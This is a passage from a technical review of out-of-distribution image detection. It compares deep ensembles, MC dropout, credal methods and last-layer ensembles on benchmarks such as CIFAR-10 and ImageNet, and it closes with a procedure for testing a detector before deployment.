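Here $f(x)$ is the list of the network's features just before its output layer, $\mu_c$ is the mean of those features for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

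The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. This is expected from the training task, because telling a cat from an airplane or a truck requires only the features of a furry animal, which dogs also have.

In a smaller test, they trained a LeNet-5 on automobiles and trucks and again showed it dogs. The network's confidence on dogs was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on trucks, and it labelled some clear photographs of dogs as trucks with high confidence.

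Both experiments used a single network, so neither measured disagreement. The overlap between cats and dogs still matters for ensembles, because a network's output layer receives only the features. If a dog and a cat have the same features, they must get the same class probabilities. An ensemble could detect the dog only if some of its members gave it different features, or if their output layers mapped those features to different probabilities. That seems unlikely for these three classes, since "cat" is the obvious choice for a dog. Training five such networks and computing their mutual information on dogs would test this directly and would take little compute.

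To measure the overlap in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish the features of ImageNet images from those of one OOD set. They call it an oracle because a real detector would not have the OOD images to learn from. Even with ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95.

They describe this shortfall as an error that no feature-based method can remove, but it limits only detectors that draw a linear boundary. A more flexible detector might separate the same features better. The shortfall also applies to one network at a time, and two networks could confuse different OOD images with familiar ones.

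Their other ImageNet results are also poor. On the "striped" class of the Textures dataset, every score they computed from logits did about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so it accepted about two in three OOD images.

The table shows which models each test used:

| Training classes | OOD images | Model | Score | Result |
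|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, cat, truck | Dogs | One ResNet-18 | Mahalanobis distance | AUROC 0.537 |
| Automobile, truck | Dogs | One LeNet-5 | Maximum softmax probability | Dogs score like trucks |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNet-OOD, Textures, iNaturalist | 14 single networks | Maximum softmax probability | Average FPR95 66.5% |
| Airplane, dog, truck | Images from other classes | Bayesian last layer on a fixed network | Maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction | Worse with more training data |

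None of these tests used a deep ensemble or MC dropout. Only the test with the Bayesian last layer used several settings of the weights, and it is the most directly relevant to epistemic uncertainty.

### What happens as the training set grows?

Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to shrink as data accumulate. Li and colleagues consider what would happen with unlimited training images. The posterior would narrow to a single setting of the weights, and members drawn from it would agree about every image. OOD images would still exist, but even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty could not detect them.

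Their experiment illustrates this with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They froze the network, trained only a linear layer on top to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to estimate the posterior over that layer's weights. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single network with the most probable weights.

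This result may not carry over to deep ensembles, because more training data need not narrow the posterior in every direction. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, adding more such images does not narrow the posterior for its weight. A linear layer on top of varied features has few such weights, but a deep network trained from scratch can have many, and can also fit the same images in several quite different ways.

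A smaller score is also not necessarily a worse one, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. In the model with one weight and $n$ training inputs equal to 1, the variance of the prediction is

$$\frac{x^2}{1+n}$$

With 99 examples, the disagreement is 0.01 for a familiar input of 1 and 0.09 for an unfamiliar input of 3. With 9,999 examples, the values are 0.0001 and 0.0009. Both have shrunk by a factor of 100, but the unfamiliar input still scores nine times as high, so the ranking is unchanged. As the members of a classifier ensemble converge, however, their averaged prediction becomes that of a single network and loses any benefit from their disagreement. Li and colleagues plotted the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction, so a pure disagreement score might have suffered less in the same experiment.

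In other experiments, Raina and Schmah found that mutual information detected letters better as the number of training digits grew. Their largest training set had 5,000 digits, so detection could still decline with more. But Mukhoti and colleagues trained ensembles on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and the ensembles' mutual information still detected SVHN well.

The argument of Li and colleagues shows that an OOD image can receive a low disagreement score even when the classifier is excellent and its epistemic uncertainty is computed exactly. How often this happens has to be measured experimentally, and it depends on the training classes and the OOD images. A network trained on three coarse classes can easily mistake a dog for a cat. Training it to also tell cats from dogs, deer and horses encourages it to learn finer features.

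### The score a detector would need

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* puts the objection in mathematical form. If ID images have probability density $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ and OOD images have density $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches a larger share of OOD images at any given false alarm rate. The formula does not use the labels.

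Mutual information and variance instead estimate what the paper calls regret, the extra loss from not knowing the true probabilities of the labels. Hofman and colleagues derived both measures from regret. Regret and the likelihood ratio can differ for the white shirts missing from FashionMNIST. If the network correctly classifies a white shirt as a shirt, its regret is low, although the image is unlike anything in the training set. For a handwritten 7, it isn't clear what the regret would be, because no clothing label is right.

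A detector can't compute the likelihood ratio without knowing something about the OOD source. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID values follow a bell curve centred at 0 and OOD values follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of the ratio is then

$$\log s(x) = \frac{x^2 - (x-2)^2}{2} = 2x - 2$$

The best detector ranks values by $x$ and has an AUROC of 0.92. A detector based only on the exact ID curve would flag values far from 0 on either side. Its AUROC is 0.86, because it gives −2 and 2 the same score. If the OOD values were centred at −2 instead, ranking by $x$ would give an AUROC of 0.08, while the detector that flags both sides would still reach 0.86. The best score for one kind of OOD image can therefore perform terribly on another.

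One way to supply the missing knowledge is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. The method worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

They also tested outlier exposure, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives an OOD example. This improved detection of most new classes, but not of MNIST digits, which differ greatly from the photographs used as OOD examples. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known-class images whose appearance had changed, such as blurred photographs.

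### How later papers have responded

Researchers who develop measures of epistemic uncertainty often test them on OOD detection, so the objection applies to their evaluations as well as to the detectors. They have responded to it in different ways.

Hofman and colleagues keep the test in their software benchmark and give the usual reason, that an image from a source the model has never seen is the prototypical case of ignorance. In their earlier comparison of three disagreement measures, they cite the objection but still include OOD detection as one of several tasks.

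*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) accepts the objection and does not use OOD detection to judge epistemic uncertainty. In its main experiments, all the test images come from the same source as the training images, so there are no OOD images to detect. It still reports additional OOD results for interested readers, on datasets including SVHN and FashionMNIST.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* measures how much the choice of test matters. It compares 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which many people labelled each image. The spread of their answers provides an estimate of the true label probabilities, which makes it possible to calculate regret. The methods that best identified high-regret images were mostly not the best at OOD detection. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because repeating a test with another random seed gave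 a similar ranking of the methods.

A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a method measures epistemic uncertainty well, though it is still a valid measure of detection. A user who only wants to catch handwritten digits among pictures of clothes does not need to care whether the score measures epistemic uncertainty.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, respond by changing the method. They mention the objection as a caveat to their own OOD tests and do not claim to resolve it, but they argue that their method is less exposed to it, because it compares each new image directly with the training images. The method predicts a credal set, which is a set of class probabilities that are all plausible given the evidence, instead of a single list. It works as follows:

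1. Train one network and record the features of every training image.
2. For a new image $x$, give each training image a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer its features are to those of $x$.
3. Add up the weights for each class. The total over all classes, $e(x)$, measures how much evidence there is near $x$, and each class's share of it gives an estimated probability $\hat p_k$.
4. Keep every list of probabilities $p$ that satisfies

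$$\text{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e(x)}$$

The OOD tests use $\alpha = 0.95$. Suppose there are two classes and the nearby images give a probability of 0.9 for "cat". If the total evidence is 50, the set runs from about 0.89 to 0.91. If it is 0.05, the set runs from about 0.23 to almost 1. The OOD score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest, so it is large when the image has few close neighbours.

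Löhr and colleagues compared this with other credal methods, using ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. One of the strongest alternatives, the credal wrapper, builds its sets from the predictions of an ensemble:

| OOD images | AUROC, set built from an ensemble | AUROC, set built from nearby training images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.918 | 0.931 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| SVHN | 0.971 | 0.980 |
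| Places365 | 0.920 | 0.941 |

The new method is ahead on every OOD set, by 0.009 to 0.021. The ensemble still has an AUROC above 0.9 on all four sets, which is strong evidence that predictions contain useful information about an image's source.

Comparing an image's features with those of the training images answers half of the objection, because the score now depends on how familiar the image is as well as on which label fits. Shared features are still a problem. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, a dog's features would be close to those of many cats, so the evidence would be high and the set narrow. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on good features and that this dependence needs closer study.

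### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Members may also agree for reasons that have little to do with the image. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) initially expected mutual information to fall as the training set grows, rise as the network grows, and be higher on OOD images than on ID images. A larger network should raise it because more weights allow more ways to fit the same data.

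The experiments testing these expectations used fully connected networks with two hidden layers, and varied the width of the layers and the number of training images. The two methods were an ensemble of ten networks and MC dropout with a rate of 0.5 and 30 passes. Ten passes gave the same results.

On MNIST, mutual information fell with more training images, as expected, but for both methods it also fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10 it followed no simple trend. It was low for wide networks with few training images, where theory predicts a peak. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the hole. Poor accuracy doesn't explain it, since the wide networks were somewhat more accurate than narrow ones trained on the same images.

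Ensembles of ten ResNet-18s, a more modern design, showed part of the same pattern when trained on CIFAR-10. Once there were at least 1,000 training images, adding more lowered mutual information, as expected, but below that number it raised it. With very little data, mutual information was also about as high for images the ensemble classified correctly as for those it got wrong, so it carried little information about which classifications were correct.

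The effect on OOD detection depended on the dataset. For networks trained on MNIST, average mutual information was higher on FashionMNIST than on digits at every width and training set size, although the gap narrowed as the ensembles' networks grew. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, the results varied much more:

| Networks | Training images | Detection of SVHN |
|---|---|---|
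| Wide | Many | Works well |
| Wide | Few | AUROC below 0.5 |
| Narrow | Many | AUROC below 0.5 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the members usually agreed more about house numbers than about the kinds of photographs they had been trained on. The failure of narrow networks trained on many images fits the argument of Li and colleagues, because the posterior should be narrowest when a small model has a lot of data. Their linear layer on a fixed network was also a small model with a lot of data. The success of wide networks trained on many images fits their argument less well.

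Fellaji and Pennerath leave the causes of the hole to future work. The length of training may partly explain it. They trained every CIFAR-10 network of this type for 200 epochs, whatever the size of the training set. If the batch size was also fixed, a network with 500 images took about a hundredth as many training steps as one with 50,000. Members that have not finished fitting the data may each be unsure about everything, and so disagree little. Training the small-data networks for the same number of steps would show whether this matters.

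### Why larger networks may disagree less

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2025) offers an explanation for the effect of network size. It begins with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose half of all the networks one might train are certain that a particular handwritten 7 is a shirt, and the other half are certain it is a coat. Single networks then disagree as much as possible for two classes, with a summed variance of 0.5 and a mutual information of 0.69 nats.

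Now average the networks in groups of ten and treat each group as one member. Most groups contain a mixture of both kinds, so they give "shirt" a probability somewhere near 0.5. Averaging $n$ independent networks divides the variance by $n$:

| Networks averaged in each member | Summed variance between members | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |
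| 100 | 0.005 | about 0.005 |

The networks have no more information about the 7 than before, but each group's entropy has risen towards 0.69 nats, so the usual formulas now count almost all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. Kirsch calls this an epistemic uncertainty collapse. It happens because large, well-trained ensembles converge to similar predictions.

Kirsch proposes that a large network may behave like an average of many smaller networks inside it, which makes it an implicit ensemble. If so, an ensemble of large networks is in effect an ensemble of ensembles, and its members will agree more as the networks grow. This would explain why Fellaji and Pennerath saw mutual information fall in wider networks on MNIST. It is also consistent with Abe and colleagues' finding that one wide network improves on largely the same images as an ensemble of narrower ones.

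The collapse doesn't necessarily harm detection, since dividing every image's variance by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. But someone who replaces an ensemble's networks with larger ones should set the threshold again using ID images. For the AUROC to fall below 0.5, disagreement must also shrink faster on OOD images than on ID images. Implicit averaging alone doesn't explain why that would happen, so it can't fully account for the hole on CIFAR-10.

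Members may also agree because each has become better at handling OOD images on its own, a case Andreas Kirsch considers in an informal note (2021). Kirsch hypothesised that an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is not generally useful for OOD detection and that its usefulness depends on the model. On one view, the right prediction for an OOD image is an even spread over all the classes, and outlier exposure trains networks to produce this. If every member improves in this way, they all agree on the even spread, so predictive entropy becomes a better detector and mutual information a worse one.

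## Do the results hold for larger images and in real use?

In tests on colour photographs, deep ensembles usually still detect OOD images better than a single network, but their advantage is small on ImageNet. MC dropout often does no better than a single network.

### House numbers and dogs

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues followed their test on digits and letters with a similar one on colour images. They trained convolutional networks on SVHN's house numbers and tested them on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. MC dropout again made overconfident predictions on the unfamiliar images, while the ensemble was more uncertain.

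They then split ImageNet into dogs and everything else, and trained large networks on the dogs alone. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates for the other images improved with more members. They did not test MC dropout on ImageNet, to save computation.

As with the letters, both results appear only as histograms of the averaged prediction's entropy or confidence. The dog test also mixes near and far OOD images, because ImageNet's other classes range from similar animals to sandwiches and vases.

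### Does recalibration rescue MC dropout?

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) challenged the finding about MC dropout. They argued that its probabilities are poorly calibrated, and that it can detect OOD images reliably once this is corrected. Their main correction was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax. With $N$ passes and logits $z_i$ from pass $i$, the averaged prediction becomes

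$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \text{softmax}(z_i / T)$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the predictions less confident. Laves and colleagues chose $T$ on 5,000 held-out in-distribution images, so the correction needs no OOD images. They used 25 passes and a form of dropout that adds Gaussian noise instead of switching units off.

To test detection, they took batches of 100 familiar images, replaced more and more of them with OOD images, and plotted the mean entropy of each batch. Without recalibration, the mean barely rose in some tests once more than half the batch was OOD, but it rose more clearly after recalibration.

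A plot of batch means is weak evidence that a detector could pick out individual images. Suppose a single network with two classes gives a familiar image a logit gap of 8 and an OOD image a gap of 6, so their entropies are 0.003 and 0.017 nats. Temperature scaling with $T = 4$ raises the entropies to 0.37 and 0.48, which makes the difference about eight times as large but leaves the order the same. With one network and two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order, so the AUROC stays the same. With more classes or several passes the order can change, but the plot does not show whether detection improved.

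The flat curves are also odd. If the network scores each image separately, replacing ten more images should change the batch mean by the same amount on average, whether they are the first ten or the last. The flattening could be due to chance, or to batch normalization using the statistics of the test batch, which would make each image's score depend on the others.

Better calibration does not fully explain the improvement either. Laves and colleagues measured the mismatch between the error rate and entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Temperature scaling roughly doubled this mismatch for a DenseNet-121 trained on SVHN, from 2.5% to 5.1%, yet that network's OOD curves were among those that improved most.

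A conference rejected the paper, and Laves and colleagues published the reviews with it. One reviewer pointed out that temperature scaling works on any ensemble. A fair comparison would therefore recalibrate the deep ensemble as well.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 under one protocol

The *probly* benchmark of Hofman and colleagues tests 23 methods in the same way and reports the AUROC for each. For ImageNet, it fine-tunes a pretrained ResNet-50. The far OOD sets are iNaturalist and Textures, and there are two near ones:

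- SSB-hard has 49,000 images from the classes most easily confused with ImageNet's.
- NINCO has 5,879 images, which its makers inspected one by one to exclude any object from an ImageNet class.

For CIFAR-10, the benchmark trains ResNet-18s from scratch. CIFAR-100 is the near OOD set, and MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 (photographs of scenes) are the far ones. The figures are averages over three runs:

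| Method | Networks | Passes per image | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 1 | 100 | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 10 | 10 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
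| Feature density (DDU) | 1 | 1 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

The ensemble beats the plain single network in every column. Its lead of 0.041 on far ImageNet images is much larger than the variation between runs, but its lead on near ImageNet images is only 0.006. Its lead of 0.016 on far CIFAR-10 images is about the same as the single network's standard deviation of 0.014, so three runs are not enough to confirm it.

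Temperature scaling takes almost no extra compute and removes much of the ensemble's advantage on ImageNet. With it, the single network is slightly ahead on near out-of-distribution images, and the ensemble's lead on far ones falls to 0.017. The ensemble may be at a disadvantage here because all ten members start from the same pretrained weights.

Even with 100 passes, MC dropout does no better than the single network on ImageNet and does worse on CIFAR-10. The score may be partly responsible, since predictive entropy from the same passes could do better. How dropout compares with the ensemble also depends on the OOD set. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, dropout is slightly ahead of the ensemble at detecting MNIST digits (0.945 against 0.939) but well behind on SVHN (0.898 against 0.948).

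Feature density performs as well as the ensemble on CIFAR-10 but much worse on near-OOD ImageNet images, so a method's rank on small images is a poor guide to its rank on large ones. Feature density may do worse there because near-OOD images share many features with the known classes, as dogs do with cats.

The labels "near" and "far" are also only a rough guide to difficulty. The ImageNet ensemble scores 0.849 on NINCO, a near set, which is higher than its scores on two far sets, Textures (0.825) and iNaturalist (0.815). On SSB-hard, also a near set, it scores 0.717.

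A detector with an AUROC of 0.82 can still miss most OOD images when the false alarm rate must be low. If the scores of ID and OOD images followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 36% of OOD images at a false alarm rate of 5%, and about 15% at 1%. The single network, with an AUROC of 0.779, would catch about 29% and 11%. These are rough conversions, because real scores do not follow bell curves exactly.

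### Getting more from the same ensemble

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of method. Hofman and colleagues also applied the credal wrapper to the same ten trained networks. For each class, the wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives, and it includes every probability distribution within those limits. The score is again the highest entropy among these distributions minus the lowest. Like mutual information, it is zero when all the members agree.

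The wrapper raised the ensemble's AUROC without further training. On ImageNet, AUROC rose from 0.783 to 0.800 for near out-of-distribution images and from 0.820 to 0.828 for far ones. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.901 to 0.918 for near images and from 0.928 to 0.952 for far ones.

The wrapper responds strongly to a single network that disagrees with the rest. If nine of ten networks give "shirt" a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.5, with the remaining probability going to "coat", the wrapper's score is 0.64 nats. If five networks give 0.99 and five give 0.5, the score is still 0.64 nats, but mutual information rises from 0.10 to 0.19 nats. Detection may improve because one network disagreeing with the others is often a sign of an unfamiliar image, though the benchmark does not test this explanation.

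Predictive variance falls further behind mutual information on ImageNet than on smaller datasets. With the deep ensemble, replacing mutual information with variance lowers the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.787 on NINCO and from 0.815 to 0.785 on iNaturalist. On CIFAR-10, the losses are only about 0.01.

The number of classes may explain the difference. Suppose two members are each certain of a different class. The summed variance is 0.5 and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. Now suppose each member spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes, with no class in common. The mutual information is still 0.69 nats, but the summed variance falls to 0.005 because squaring shrinks small probabilities. A thousand classes allow much more of this kind of disagreement than ten do.

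### Cheaper substitutes

In the *probly* experiments, a single ImageNet network took about 3 hours to fine-tune and an ensemble about 25. On CIFAR-10, the times were about half an hour and 5 hours. Several methods try to avoid this cost:

| Method | Work beyond one ordinary network | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Nine more networks | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
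| Laplace approximation | A fit around the trained weights | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| BatchEnsemble | Small sets of extra weights for each member | 0.875 | 0.905 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| SubEnsemble | Ten output layers | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Decalibration | A search over logit shifts | 0.616 | 0.600 | 0.644 | 0.678 |

On ImageNet, the Laplace approximation performs as well as the ensemble but needs only one trained network. But on CIFAR-10, it does slightly worse than a plain single network. BatchEnsemble is not clearly better than a single network on either dataset. SubEnsemble is no better than guessing on CIFAR-10, which suggests that its ten output layers give nearly the same predictions.

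In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this collapse. Their ensembles also share one frozen network and differ only in their final layers. Forcing the members' weights apart may not prevent the collapse, because different weights can still give the same output. For example, if two features always have equal values, a member that uses only one of them and a member that uses only the other will always agree.

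They therefore penalize similarity in what the members compute. Each of $K$ members turns the shared features into $D$ numbers before making its prediction. For $N$ images, the results form a table $Z$ with $N$ rows and $KD$ columns, shifted so that each column averages zero. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{KD}\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}Z^{\top}Z - I \right\rVert_F^2$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries. The penalty is zero when every column has a variance of 1 and no two columns are correlated.

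To test it, they trained networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as near OOD and used SVHN as far OOD. They used mutual information as the score and averaged ten runs:

| Frozen network | What the penalty separates | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 0.843 | 0.892 |
| ResNet-18 | Members' computed values | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Weights | 0.878 | 0.922 |
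| WideResNet-28-10 | Members' computed values | 0.881 | 0.946 |

The new penalty helped most on far out-of-distribution images, with gains of 0.020 and 0.024, and classification accuracy did not change. An extra layer without the penalty did much worse, so the penalty produced the gain. The ensemble needs only one pass through the main network, plus the small final layers.

With a smaller network, the method also recovered part of a deep ensemble's disagreement on familiar images. The variance was 0.00005 with separated weights, 0.0093 with the new penalty and 0.0221 for ten separate networks. More disagreement on familiar images can raise false alarms, so it helps only if disagreement on OOD images rises by more.

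Better shared features made a larger difference than either penalty. When Gillis and colleagues replaced a small network (82% accurate) with a WideResNet (94% accurate), a last-layer ensemble with no penalty improved from 0.697 to 0.845 on SVHN.

### Decalibrating a single network

Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, avoid training members altogether. Their method deliberately makes one trained network's predictions worse, and measures how far they can move before they fit the training data too poorly:

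1. Choose a class $k$ and add a number $t$ to its logit on every training image.
2. Find the lowest and highest $t$ at which the probability of all the training labels together is still at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its original value.
3. Apply those two shifts to a new image to get the lowest and highest plausible probability of class $k$.
4. Repeat for every class, then score the image in the same way as the credal wrapper.

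If the network originally gives the class a probability $p_k$, a shift of $t$ changes it to

$$\frac{p_k e^t}{1 - p_k + p_k e^t}$$

Because the method needs only logits, it works on large pretrained models that would be too expensive to retrain. However, the limits on $t$ are the same for every new image, so the score depends only on the single network's probabilities. If the network classifies a handwritten 7 as a trouser with high confidence, the image will still get a low score.

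The score can also be low when the network is very unsure. Suppose there are two classes and $t$ can run from −0.5 to 0.5:

| Original probability of the top class | Plausible range | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.984 to 0.994 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.03 |

A prediction split evenly across the classes gets the lowest score, because entropy changes slowly near its maximum. Out-of-distribution images that produce such predictions could therefore go undetected.

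This may help to explain the poor results in *probly*, where the method did far worse than the single network's ordinary score. The decalibration paper reports better results, with AUROC values only slightly below those of ensemble-based credal methods. A different value of $\alpha$ might account for part of the gap, since *probly* used 0.5. Until someone resolves the conflict, it would be unwise to use decalibration for detection without comparing it with the maximum softmax probability.

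### Unusual galaxies

OOD detection suits sky surveys because they photograph far more galaxies than astronomers can inspect. A classifier must assign a merging galaxy, a rare shape or a camera fault to one of its known classes, so astronomers may miss the objects they most want to see.

Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained a ResNet-34 to sort galaxies into nine shapes, using labels from volunteers. They compared an ordinary network with one trained using a method called IsoMaxPlus, and then added MC dropout to the latter. IsoMaxPlus learns a typical point, or prototype, for each class. If $d_j$ is the distance from an image's features to the prototype of class $j$, the training probability of class $k$ is

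$$p_k = \frac{e^{-E d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-E d_j}}$$

The method uses the number $E$ to sharpen the probabilities during training and drops it afterwards. With two classes at distances of 1 and 2 and $E = 10$, the nearer class has a probability of 0.99995 in training but 0.73 in use. The OOD score is the distance to the nearest prototype, much as in DUQ.

The galaxy classifier was about 97% accurate. With the threshold set to keep 95% of ID images, IsoMaxPlus rejected nearly 90% more OOD images than the ordinary network. This relative gain doesn't determine the final detection rate, because a rise from 10% to 19% and a rise from 50% to 95% are both gains of 90%.

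Prakash and colleagues credit this improvement to the distances, not to dropout. They use the variance across dropout passes to measure how uncertain the model is about ambiguous galaxies. Adding dropout to IsoMaxPlus raised the calibration error slightly, from 0.0026 to 0.0033, though both values were well below the ordinary network's 0.0095. The study shows a scientific use for dropout variance, but it is not evidence that the variance detects unfamiliar galaxies.

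The choice of training images could also cause false alarms in real use. Prakash and colleagues kept only galaxies on which enough volunteers agreed. The required agreement ranged from 93% to 96% for four classes and from 50% to 86% for the other five. This gives the network clear examples, but a survey also contains many ordinary galaxies that divide volunteers. A threshold set on the clear examples could flag a far larger share of these ambiguous galaxies as out-of-distribution than its nominal false alarm rate.

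The galaxy study used existing records, as did the hospital test by Toure and Stephens, in which newborns were the unfamiliar patients. Tests on existing records cannot show how often staff would act on a flag, or how detection would change as cameras, patients and procedures change.

### How to test a detector before using it

A test for a particular use needs to copy the conditions of that use as closely as possible. The following procedure addresses the main weaknesses of the published comparisons:

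1. **Set a limit on false alarms.** Base it on how many flagged images people can check. If a telescope takes 100,000 images a night and astronomers can inspect 500, the false alarm rate must be below 0.5%.

2. **Fix the threshold on held-out ID images.** Take them from the place where the detector will work, and include the ambiguous ones. Low rates require many images. With 1,000 images and a target of 0.5%, only about five lie above the threshold, so the true rate could easily be nearly twice the target. With 10,000 images, it will usually be within about 0.15 percentage points.

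3. **Test on several near and far OOD sets that played no part in tuning.** Choose the dropout rate, the temperature, the number of members and the score beforehand, using ID images or separate OOD sets. Then report each test set by itself. An average can hide a large difference, like the one between SSB-hard and NINCO.

4. **Report the share of OOD images missed at the fixed threshold.** AUROC can be a useful addition, but it does not give this number. The size of the test set matters here too. If a detector misses 30% of 400 OOD images, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way.

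5. **Repeat the training.** Each repeat of a ten-member ensemble needs ten new networks. Five repeats on ImageNet would take about 125 hours at the speed reported for *probly*. Drawing many overlapping ensembles from one small pool of networks is cheaper, but it makes the results look more stable than they are.

6. **Compare with a single network that uses the same total compute.** This network can be larger, train for longer or both, and it should have temperature scaling if the ensemble does. Match the cost of each prediction as well. Smaller ensembles also belong in the comparison. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the classification error from 22.2% to 19.1% by going from one network to five, but five more reduced it only to 18.7%.

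7. **Run the detector alongside the existing process before relying on it.** People should check a random sample of the accepted images as well as the flagged ones, because only the accepted images can reveal misses. The sample must be large. If 1% of incoming images are OOD and the detector misses half of them, 1,000 accepted images will contain only about five.
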